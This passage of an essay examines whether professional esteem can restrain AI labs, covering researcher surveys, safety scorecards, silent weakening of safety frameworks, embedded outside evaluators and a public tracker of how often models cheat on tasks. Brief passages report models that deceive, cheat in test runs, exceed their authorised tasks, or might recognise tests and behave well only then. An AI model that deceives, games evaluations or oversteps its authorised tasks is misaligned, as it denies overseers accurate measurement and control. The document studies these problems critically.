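O'Keefe's closest precedent is an AMA rule, applied to chiropractors, that doctors should practise scientific medicine and not associate professionally with anyone who didn't. In 1983 a federal appeals court agreed to weigh the rule's effects, and after a fuller hearing the courts held that the AMA's boycott was illegal. O'Keefe does not predict that an AI rule would survive such a review. A professional society that told all its members to shun an AI researcher it considered reckless would therefore be taking a legal risk, though an individual researcher may privately refuse to work with him.

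Congress could remove much of this antitrust risk by creating a board like Sharma's and supervising it. Until then, engineers are legally safest with rules about honesty and competence. In 2015 the ethics board of the engineers' society ruled that a computer engineer should not write software that would understate the pollution from power plants. O'Keefe knows of no antitrust challenge to safety rules of that kind. A society of AI engineers could probably forbid its members to hide a model's failed test with little legal risk, but forbidding them to build the model would be much riskier.

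## Surveys and interviews: whose respect AI developers seek

A professional body for AI engineers could shame its members only for conduct that the members themselves would look down on. Whether that would include careless testing depends on what AI developers admire, and researchers don't seem to have published any survey that asks them this directly. Researchers have asked developers what they worry about, interviewed a few about their colleagues, and counted their publications.

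### Thousands of answers, few of them from the labs

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a public archive. About 7.6 percent started the survey, and the analysis covers 4,260 people. Of these, 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations, and the rest, fewer than 1,000 people, worked in industry or government. Lab employees who hadn't posted a paper since 2020 weren't invited. Only 8 percent of those who named a country worked in China.

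Two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for what those systems do. A profession could build on that belief, although agreeing with it in a questionnaire doesn't commit anyone to act on it. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI, but they hardly differed from academics on some questions. For example, 43 percent of them and 47 percent of academics wanted companies to get creators' explicit permission before training on their work. Working for a company may not change people's values much, or the company researchers who answer a university's email may be the ones who still think like academics.

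About half of respondents thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, and they were much more likely than those who doubted this to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Believing AGI is inevitable could weaken researchers' esteem for caution, because they would have less reason to admire a colleague for delaying AGI.

Only 3 percent named human extinction or a similar catastrophe as their biggest worry about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers in a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Their median answer was 5 percent, and a minority with much higher estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2 percent. The two results are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 5 percent chance and still worry more about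 fraud. Neither result shows what a researcher would think of a colleague who asked for another month of tests.

Surveys of people inside the labs are only beginning. AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has invited staff at six companies to say anonymously what stops them from raising concerns, and it promises a report. In *Prestige Tax*, James-Hartree (2026) asked junior staff at AI safety organisations what they keep to themselves, on the theory that it is hard to contradict someone whose papers you studied at university. The post cites research in other workplaces suggesting that new employees arrive willing to speak up and learn to keep quiet within a year, but there is no equivalent evidence yet for AI.

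A better survey would describe two colleagues, one who delayed a release to repeat a test and one who shipped it on time, and ask lab employees which they respected more. Employees would then guess how their coworkers had answered, which would show whether they underestimate one another's respect for caution.

### What researchers say about one another

Interviews address esteem more directly. *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (Nathan and Hyams, 2022) draws on interviews with 15 people in companies, universities and civil society, about half of them in AI and half in biotechnology. More than a third were at the top of their field, and four-fifths worked in the United States. The researchers began with their own contacts, asked for further names and then filled gaps, so the sample was not meant to be representative. They submitted the paper in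 January 2021, so the interviews took place before ChatGPT was released.

Nathan and Hyams found four themes in the interviews. They call the first the "engineering mindset", a love of understanding and building things that leaves little curiosity about rules and policy. One senior AI researcher found policy "boring and distressing" and would have preferred never to think about it. Another said computer scientists know somebody will have to build institutions to control their work, but think "it's somebody else's job". Many of the American doctors who failed to report a dangerous colleague gave the same excuse.

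The second theme was self-government. Several interviewees thought scientists had to help govern their own fields because nobody else understood them well enough. A biologist who helped set up a voluntary scheme for companies that make DNA to order said he had to "stare down" people who thought a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who released it. The scheme covers about 80 percent of orders. His disapproval may have helped create a norm, though companies also had reason to fear that such a sale would ruin them.

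Under the third theme, incentives, interviewees said that technical work pays best and so attracts the best problem-solvers. One described people with technical skills leaving Washington for higher salaries in California. The fourth theme was norms, including fashion. Funders preferred "sexier" research to dull work that would make DNA synthesis safer, and one AI researcher said that only a small minority of the field took the danger of misaligned AI seriously. A few interviewees said that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, kept people interested in governance.

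Many interviewees also described themselves as unusual in their field for caring about policy. Nathan and Hyams offer two explanations. People who care about policy may be more likely to agree to an interview about it, or scientists may care more than they admit to one another, like the American students who overestimated how much their peers approved of drinking. The second explanation would make esteem easier to use, because it is easier to correct a false belief about colleagues than to change what those colleagues value. We can't tell from fifteen interviews which explanation is right.

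### The safety community as an audience

Some lab employees belong to the AI safety community, which extends well beyond their employer. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how this community recruits people and decides what to believe, drawing on its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The paper describes an imaginary student who reads about AI risk in a student group, chooses a career because of it, joins a company that builds language models, and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. People on those forums have shaped her idea of a good career.

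That resembles a professional identity, without the licence or the disciplinary board. It could give her the courage to object at work, because she would keep the community's respect even if her manager was annoyed. Ahmed and colleagues criticise the community's influence. Their study doesn't measure how many lab employees belong to it or whether membership changes what they do.

The community is also less independent of the labs than a profession ought to be. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that most safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area have close friends, colleagues or partners at their own organisation or at a frontier lab. The founder and several researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests the labs' models, came from frontier labs. An evaluator who writes a harsh report may therefore have to socialise with the people it criticises. Transformer's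 main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the largest funders of AI safety work.

This community's publications partly reflect what it admires. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, made up 35 percent of them. Only 0.8 percent used data from deployed systems, and 0.4 percent audited a system. According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability misguided and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. If he is right, a lab can influence what its outside critics find impressive.

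Checking other people's work seems to bring little prestige. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on making AI systems do what people intend. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its main claim, although nine discussed their own limitations. Ten papers is a very small sample, and auditors often publish reports on their own websites instead of in journals. Still, a young researcher who wanted to be admired would probably invent a method rather than spend a year checking someone else's.

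### Citations, pay and job offers

Scientists cite work they find useful, so citations are a rough sign of professional standing. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. When a paper had authors from several institutions, the researchers split its citations among those institutions.

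| | Papers | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 22 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 78 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more total citations for work on safety and reliability than any of the universities. A researcher who wants other scientists to read her safety work therefore has a reason to join one of these labs, whatever she thinks of its caution.

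These averages are fragile. The data left out about 13,000 citations of one famous OpenAI paper, which would raise OpenAI's average from 278 to more than 470. An AI model sorted the papers by topic from their titles and abstracts, and may have made mistakes. People also cite a company's paper because they use its product, whether or not they admire its authors. The study can't show that researchers choose jobs for the citations.

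*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) followed researchers' careers and found that those who wrote fewer but more influential papers were more likely to move from universities to companies. After moving, they received on average twice as many citations as academics, though much of that gap could exist because the researchers who moved were already more influential.

Citations may also be losing their importance inside the labs. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and cite reporting that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. When a lab keeps a researcher's best work secret, only her colleagues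 can admire it, so their opinion becomes more important to her relative to that of scientists elsewhere.

Pay also draws people to the labs. According to Transformer, the average doctoral student in computer science receives about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. A job at a lab impresses later employers too. Applicants for safety work benefit from personal connections. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Hiring this way helps people who get along with the community and may hurt those who have criticised its leading members.

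Little public evidence shows what earns promotion at a frontier lab, and no figures seem to exist on whether safety-minded researchers move to labs they consider more careful. Fortune reported an Anthropic researcher's resignation over safety in September 2026, but single departures can't show a pattern. A useful study would spend five years following everyone who had worked on safety at the main labs, record where each went next, and ask them why. It would need to compare them with other engineers, who also change jobs often.

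### Should outsiders honour or shun lab staff?

People who worry about AI disagree over how to treat friends who work at the labs. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen argues that safety researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do more harm than good. He thinks they can't keep up with the complexity their colleagues are adding, that their methods help make products more useful, and that managers under competitive pressure can move them to other work. He also argues that their presence makes a lab look serious about safety, which helps it recruit idealistic engineers and win over politicians. Ellen wants career advisers to stop recommending the labs, so that the whole community withdraws its approval at once. He said he would still welcome employees who narrowed the purposes of the labs' systems, though he doubted that their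 leaders would allow it.

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks nobody should work for the labs. In the discussion of her 2025 post *Selling out to AI companies is bad*, one participant argued that people soften their criticism of the labs because they want to cooperate with staff there or defer to their friends. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, agreed that this might keep some people quiet but thought the hope of a job in AI policy had a greater effect. Another participant said that nearly everyone who joins a lab expects to influence it more than it influences them, and that they can't all be right.

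On the other side, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours told Ellen that a job at a lab, sometimes even one outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers. Another participant in that discussion argued that if safety-minded people refuse these jobs, less skilled and less concerned people will take them, and the lab will look just as respectable. They also thought that an engineer who builds models and worries about them is harder to dismiss than someone whose job is to worry. A 2023 post, *Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, described even a party joke about a friend's employer as a sign of a worrying trend.

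In the theory of esteem, the incentive to behave well depends on the difference between what an audience thinks of people who do and what it thinks of people who don't. Suppose a researcher at Anthropic values her outside friends' admiration at 5 and their contempt at −5. If they admire everyone at the lab, she gets 5 whether she objects to a rushed release or keeps quiet, and if they despise everyone there, she gets −5 either way, so neither attitude gives her a reason to object. If they admired her for objecting and despised her for keeping quiet, she would be 10 better off objecting.

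Ellen and Elmore have a good point about uncritical friendship, but blanket contempt has the same flaw once someone has taken the job. Such contempt can only work as a boycott, by persuading people to leave or not to join. The first to leave would probably be those who care most about outsiders' opinions, like the scrupulous participants in the wage experiments who left the harmful task to somebody else. Those who stayed would mostly have their colleagues to impress. Hume's politicians learned to despise their opponents' complaints in much the same way.

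A boycott could still be worthwhile if the labs couldn't replace the people they lost. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, so labs could probably replace junior staff easily. Losing a few senior researchers might slow the labs down, but they are also the people whose objections managers find hardest to ignore.

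Defenders of insiders also have to show that safety-minded employees change decisions, not just that they hold better opinions while carrying out the same ones. Ellen replied that engineers can believe their company is adding to the risk of extinction and still go along with it because their colleagues do.

Under the theory, it is better for friends to stay in touch with the employee and make their respect depend on what she does. But they rarely know this. Confidentiality rules hide most objections employees raise, so friends might have to settle for asking whether she has put any in writing and trusting her answer.

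### A pledge to stop together

In May 2026 a post on the forum LessWrong, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposed a way for lab employees to act without standing out. Each would promise to pause work on making models more capable. The pause would last a set number of months and begin only if enough employees at every frontier lab made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or turn up and work only on safety. It suggested including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

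The plan starts with a survey to find out which version of the pledge people would accept. A website would then check signatories' names and employers, keep the names secret, and publish only the number from each lab, without naming the labs. If every lab reached the threshold, the website would publish all the signatories' names. The author took the idea partly from biologists who agreed not to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules, which might be impossible to control.

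The proposal assumes that many researchers already want to slow down but keep working because each feels powerless alone. If so, the published totals could show them that others feel the same way. Because signatures are secret at first, nobody can earn admiration by signing, which should keep out people who only want to look brave. Esteem starts to matter once the names become public, because anyone who keeps working will then have visibly broken a promise to colleagues.

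But the totals could also discourage people. If only a handful signed at each lab, researchers who had hoped their colleagues shared their concerns would learn that few were willing to act on them. The author thinks even a low count would be useful evidence that governments can't leave the industry to regulate itself.

Another problem is that every lab must reach the threshold, so one lab's shortfall releases everyone from the promise. If the threshold is 50 and three labs have 27, 98 and 125 signatures, none of the 250 people who signed has to stop work. With seven labs in two rival countries, a researcher might sign precisely because she expects never to have to stop, in which case her signature is little evidence of her courage. Leaving out the least willing labs would make the promise more serious, but those labs could keep working during the pause. Someone who replied to the post estimated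 that the less trustworthy labs were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need people from xAI to join.

The same person suggested that progress might depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, which would make a walkout less effective. The author thought the labs still needed their researchers but agreed that this might not last. The personal risks also vary. An employee on an H-1B work visa who lost her job would have 60 days to find a new sponsor, and researchers in China might face trouble from the government. The author had found no completely safe way to confirm that someone worked at a lab without the employer finding out.

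Later events gave some support to the idea that concern is widespread. A saved copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* signatory list (2026) shows that 1,134 lab employees had signed the petition by July 28. Nearly a quarter of them (267) signed anonymously, even though signing did not commit anyone to stop work.

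## What AI companies did: scorecards, safety documents and criticism from rivals

Employees can sign a petition, but their company decides what to publish about a model and when to release it. Since 2024, outsiders have graded AI companies on safety, researchers at rival labs have criticised them by name, and independent evaluators have moved into the companies' offices. Soon afterwards, companies often made changes, usually to what they disclosed. It is much harder to find a company that changed how it trained or released a model, and harder still to show that it did so because it wanted esteem.

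### Two ways to grade a lab

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company stated the most harm it would accept, such as a number of deaths from a biological weapon. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0 percent, if the framework didn't address it, to 100 percent, if the framework covered it perfectly. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

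Half of the twelve companies scored 18 percent or less. A company that copied the best of them on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most could have promised much more just by adopting commitments that others had already made. All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

These scores measure what companies promise, not whether they do it. xAI scored 75 percent for committing to tell the public about risks, although it had released its model Grok 4 without the test results it had promised. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that had also helped G42, which came third among the twelve companies, to write its framework.

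The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as promises. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. It used public documents, news reports, test results and a survey of the companies, and sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas:

- how a company assesses risks
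- the harm its products already do
- its safety framework
- its plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities
- its governance, including protection for whistleblowers
- how much it tells outsiders

Seven experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. No company got more than a C+ overall, and the best grade for controlling very advanced AI was a D+.

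The table shows both sets of results for the five companies that appear in both.

| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Index grade, winter 2025 | Index grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | D | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The two methods produce the same top and bottom for this group but order the middle differently. Meta's framework describes in more detail how a disaster might happen, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The index also counts safety research and testing, where Google DeepMind does better. Each company can therefore cite the ranking that places it higher.

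A company can also raise its index grade without making any model safer. Ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information, including one for whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Rewarding disclosure is reasonable, since outsiders can't judge a company that tells them nothing. But the institute admits that it can't verify what companies report, and that its method may undervalue things that are hard to observe, such as safety culture.

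### What happened after the grades

In the first index, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, with Meta failing. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that reproduces coverage from IEEE Spectrum, quotes the institute's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that the purpose was "not to shame anybody". But a public failing grade is embarrassing, and by summer 2026 Meta's grade had risen to a D+ after it ran more tests and published a more detailed framework.

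Grades may have contributed to this, but the law explains it at least as well. The new framework appeared as California and the European Union were starting to require such documents, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also expanded theirs. The Wisconsin hospital study compared hospitals with and without public grades, but nobody can make that comparison here because the index grades every leading lab.

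xAI went the other way. It fell from a D to an F between the last two editions, and for the first time it did not answer the survey. The institute had also added indicators on serious incidents and military work, and the reviewers criticised xAI harshly over Grok's production of sexual images of minors, so some of the fall may reflect a change in what the index measured. Still, a company whose leaders don't value the reviewers' opinion has little reason to improve for their sake.

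Whistleblowing policies are a clearer example of disclosure following embarrassment. In the summer of 2025 only OpenAI had published its full policy, and according to the Future of Life Institute's index that summer, it did so only after journalists revealed how tightly it restricted criticism by former staff. A year later Anthropic had published one too. By then California's law protected whistleblowers, which may have made publication easier. The reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not treated dissenters as well as their policies suggested.

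### Changes that companies didn't announce

A scorecard describes a company's framework on a single day, and the company can rewrite that framework later. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often companies did this without telling readers what had changed.

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced individual commitments from one version to the next. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what would happen after a bad result. Zhu then read the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and asked whether someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

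OpenAI's revision of its framework shows how the measure works. It made 42 material changes. Its changelog clearly identified 18 of them, mentioned the general subject of another 14, and omitted 10. On a strict standard, which counts a vague mention as silence, the silent share is

(14 + 10) ÷ 42 = 57 percent.

On a lenient standard, which counts only complete omissions, it is 10 ÷ 42, or 24 percent.

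The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 material changes, of which 64 percent were silent on the strict standard and 30 percent on the lenient one. These figures exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions.

Of 306 changes to existing commitments, including xAI's, three-quarters weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. On the strict standard, companies were silent on 70 percent of these changes, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind once defined a dangerous level of AI-assisted research partly as progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate. It dropped that figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

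Companies may do this because they want credit for new safeguards and hope to avoid blame for lost ones, or the people who write changelogs may just be more interested in what they have added. Zhu doesn't claim to know their motives.

The exact percentages are uncertain. Versions of Claude, Anthropic's own model, did much of the coding, and only Zhu coded the changes by hand. The models often disagreed about whether an account had announced a change fully or only partly. The strict figure also falls to 49 percent if one counts whole sections of a document instead of single commitments.

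California's law requires a company to justify material changes to its framework, but the company can explain why it revised the document without listing what it changed. The strict rate was 60 percent in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent in the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show any effect. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. This would take very little work and would help readers notice when a company had removed a promise.

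### xAI and the missing system card

In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company apologised and, at about the same time, released a more capable model, Grok 4, without a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, points out that xAI had promised, along with other labs at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to be open about its models' abilities and risks.

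Researchers at rival labs objected publicly. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's approach to safety "completely irresponsible", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers decry 'reckless' safety culture at Elon Musk's xAI*. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reports that Barak named four other companies that usually published such cards. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but gave no results.

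This was the kind of professional disesteem Frank and Pettit recommend, and it came from people whose work xAI's engineers would know. But the critics had an interest in making a competitor look bad, and xAI's rivals had lapses too. Google and OpenAI had both released models before their system cards were ready, and OpenAI had published no card for GPT-4.1, according to *OpenAI & Anthropic Researchers Criticize XAI Safety Culture*. Still, system cards had become common enough that a company without one stood out.

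On August 20, about six weeks after the release, xAI published a framework and the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The card revealed that Grok 4 was much better than human experts at some biology problems. On a virology troubleshooting test, two versions scored 60 and 71 percent, compared with 22 percent for experts. xAI reported that it had added filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons, and that Grok 4 now refused nearly all harmful requests.

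Both the card and the safeguards came late. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards when it came out. About a week after xAI published the card, the model would still explain how to make the nerve agent sarin if asked directly, but it stopped soon afterwards. So xAI seems to have changed the product as well as the documentation.

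Several things besides the rivals' criticism could have caused it. The Hitler episode had embarrassed xAI in front of customers. The company had also published a draft framework in February and missed its own three-month deadline for a new version. The card mentions customers in the EU, where the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply that August. These pressures coincided within a few weeks, and no public evidence shows which of them influenced xAI's managers.

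The quality of the documents suggests that xAI mainly wanted to be able to say it had published something. Its framework allowed it to release a model if the model lied on fewer than half of the questions in MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 lied on 43 percent. A week later xAI released a coding model that lied on 71.9 percent, and argued that this didn't matter much because the model was less capable and meant for programmers. Stelling and colleagues found that the new framework also weakened the draft's promise to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards. Within two days xAI removed from the card the name of the British government institute that had tested Grok 4, without announcing the change or updating the card's date.

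But xAI kept publishing model cards, including one for Grok 4 Fast in September 2025, one for Grok 4.1 in November and one for Grok 4.20 the following April. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) begins with a list of corrections. California's law could explain the cards from 2026, since xAI's December 2025 framework cites it, but the law wasn't yet in force when the first few appeared. Public criticism may have helped establish the practice, and the law may then have kept it in place.

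### Anthropic's promise to pause

Frank and Pettit hoped that a bold public promise would restrain a company, because breaking it would be so damaging. Anthropic made one of the boldest promises in the industry. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, it committed to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough, whatever its competitors did.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0, under which it would consider a pause, depending partly on what other companies were doing. It published a long explanation, which Stelling and colleagues contrast favourably with the unexplained changes at other companies. But Zhu found that the explanation failed to identify 58 of the revision's 86 material changes clearly, and didn't mention 27 of them at all, including the loss of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might require stronger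 safeguards. Of the 86 changes, 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment, only four strengthened one, and 26 were additions.

Anthropic had a serious argument that if a careful lab stops while others continue, the least careful may end up in the lead and the world may be no safer. Announcing that a promise was a mistake is also more honest than leaving it in place and ignoring it. But rivals' refusal to pause was the most predictable reason for wanting to break the promise, and a promise that can be dropped for that reason does little to restrain anyone in a race.

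One of the index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", yet the company's overall grade stayed at C+ and it kept first place. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments. A company loses less esteem by breaking a promise if its rivals are breaking theirs. The retreat may have hurt Anthropic in other ways, for instance by reducing its own researchers' trust, but nobody has measured this.

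Anthropic could also change the pause commitment without outside approval. If an outside body had needed to agree, Anthropic would at least have had to persuade someone whose income didn't depend on the next model. The next revision, version 3.1, was far smaller. It made five material changes, and Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing all of them. Readers needed such a copy most for version 3.0, but Anthropic didn't publish one, though it has for five of its seven revisions.

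Anthropic did keep another public commitment at a cost. The Future of Life Institute reports that the company lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. This refusal was easier to hold to than a pause, since Anthropic lost one customer but could keep competing with other labs. It may also have won the company admiration from staff and other customers. The index's reviewers still criticised Anthropic's remaining military work.

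In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed slowing down or pausing frontier development if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time and could check on one another. The institute notes that neither company said what would trigger a pause or end it. A careless lab could endorse this as easily as a careful one, because it would not have to do anything until everyone else agreed.

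### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, whether or not its rivals did the same. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started. Six METR staff received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to remove some sensitive information (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

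A year earlier, none of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied had promised evaluators this freedom to publish. Anthropic's stated reason was to be publicly accountable for decisions whose details it couldn't publish. It also cited its pledge in the White House accord to work with outside evaluators. Amodei made his commitment about two weeks before the accord, so the accord can't be the whole explanation, although the companies may have known it was coming.

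The first large report showed how much the right to redact matters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the removals and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

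METR had encountered less secrecy when it had less access. Early in 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, with a few listed exceptions, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Evaluators who see more of a company's work will also see more of its trade secrets. Anthropic's reason for the November redactions is plausible, and keeping those secrets may slow the race. But companies can also use redactions to hide embarrassing information from the public, and readers have to trust METR to tell the difference.

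Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues against relying on METR as a check on Anthropic because METR's staff are too few and too close to Anthropic's, and because Anthropic can withdraw their access whenever it likes. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An auditor with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Such ties might make METR's staff reluctant to write a harsh report, but they might also make the company's staff mind such a report more, since people tend to care more about criticism from someone they respect.

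METR has already changed some of what Anthropic publishes. In May 2026 it updated its review of part of an Anthropic risk report and expected the company to revise the public version to match. That is useful, but it only changes a document. The evaluators' announced job at Anthropic is to check whether the company keeps its commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and training. This role makes them better informed than the outsider Frank and Pettit would put on a company's committees, but less able to challenge executives before they make decisions.

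OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with four organisations that study or test AI models: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The announcement came a month after Anthropic's, which would fit either two labs competing to look responsible or two labs carrying out the same accord.

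Using four organisations makes it harder for a lab to silence criticism by falling out with one of them. The delays are more worrying, because a warning that appears after a model's release is much less useful. It would be better to delay the redacted evidence instead. The labs could agree that evaluators will publish it after two years, when it would be worth little to competitors.

### The model OpenAI held back

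On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether it does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

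This is the best recent case of a company changing a release and not just a document. OpenAI gave up a product launch in a fiercely competitive market. It also explained its reason publicly, which lets other people admire the decision and makes it harder for the company to ignore a similar result later.

Esteem is only one of several possible explanations. The New York Times had revealed that month that OpenAI had dismissed safety warnings, so another incident would have been especially damaging. The White House accord came the next day. The government had also begun to intervene in releases. That summer OpenAI limited an early version of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #77*, and Anthropic had to restrict two of its models. OpenAI may have expected trouble if it released a model that had failed the company's own tests.

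Customers would have minded these faults too, so concern for sales could have led to the same decision. The case would be stronger evidence of esteem's influence if the model had pleased customers and endangered only other people.

The sacrifice may also have been small. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for a new model. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company wrote that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how many models OpenAI has held back and how many it has released despite a worrying result, both of which the embedded evaluators could count.

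### Counting how often models cheat

In early December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how often AI models cheat on tasks. It covers 25 scenarios, and the rates vary greatly between models.

| Model | Company | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
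| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The tracker avoids some weaknesses of the earlier scorecards. Gray Swan runs the tests itself, so a company can't improve its score by answering a survey or writing a longer framework. xAI had been publishing model cards for more than a year, and its model still cheated in half its runs. OpenAI had shelved a model two months earlier, partly for deception, and its low rate fits its account of having fixed the problem. The tracker also scores each model separately. Google made both the third model in the table and the last, and a single grade for the company would hide that difference.

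It is too early to know whether any company will train its models differently because of the tracker. If the rates fall, the reason may be that customers don't want to pay for models that cheat. The rates could also fall without the models becoming more honest. A lab could train its models on scenarios similar to the tests, or a model could learn to recognise the tests and behave well only during them, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did with emissions tests.

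Gray Swan could check for this by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them regularly. If a company's model stopped cheating on the public scenarios but cheated as often as before on the secret ones, the company would have improved its score without improving its model. Publishing the cheating rates for both sets would embarrass the company for doing this.

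## What AI employees did: open letters, resignations and dismissals

Most arguments about safety inside an AI company never become public. Outsiders usually learn of one because an employee signed a public letter, resigned or lost a job. The risks vary a lot. An employee may risk nothing by signing a petition that the chief executive has also signed, while resigning in protest can mean giving up a fortune.

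### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who said he had resigned in protest after losing confidence in OpenAI (Fortune, 2024), refused to sign. He expected this to cost him about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

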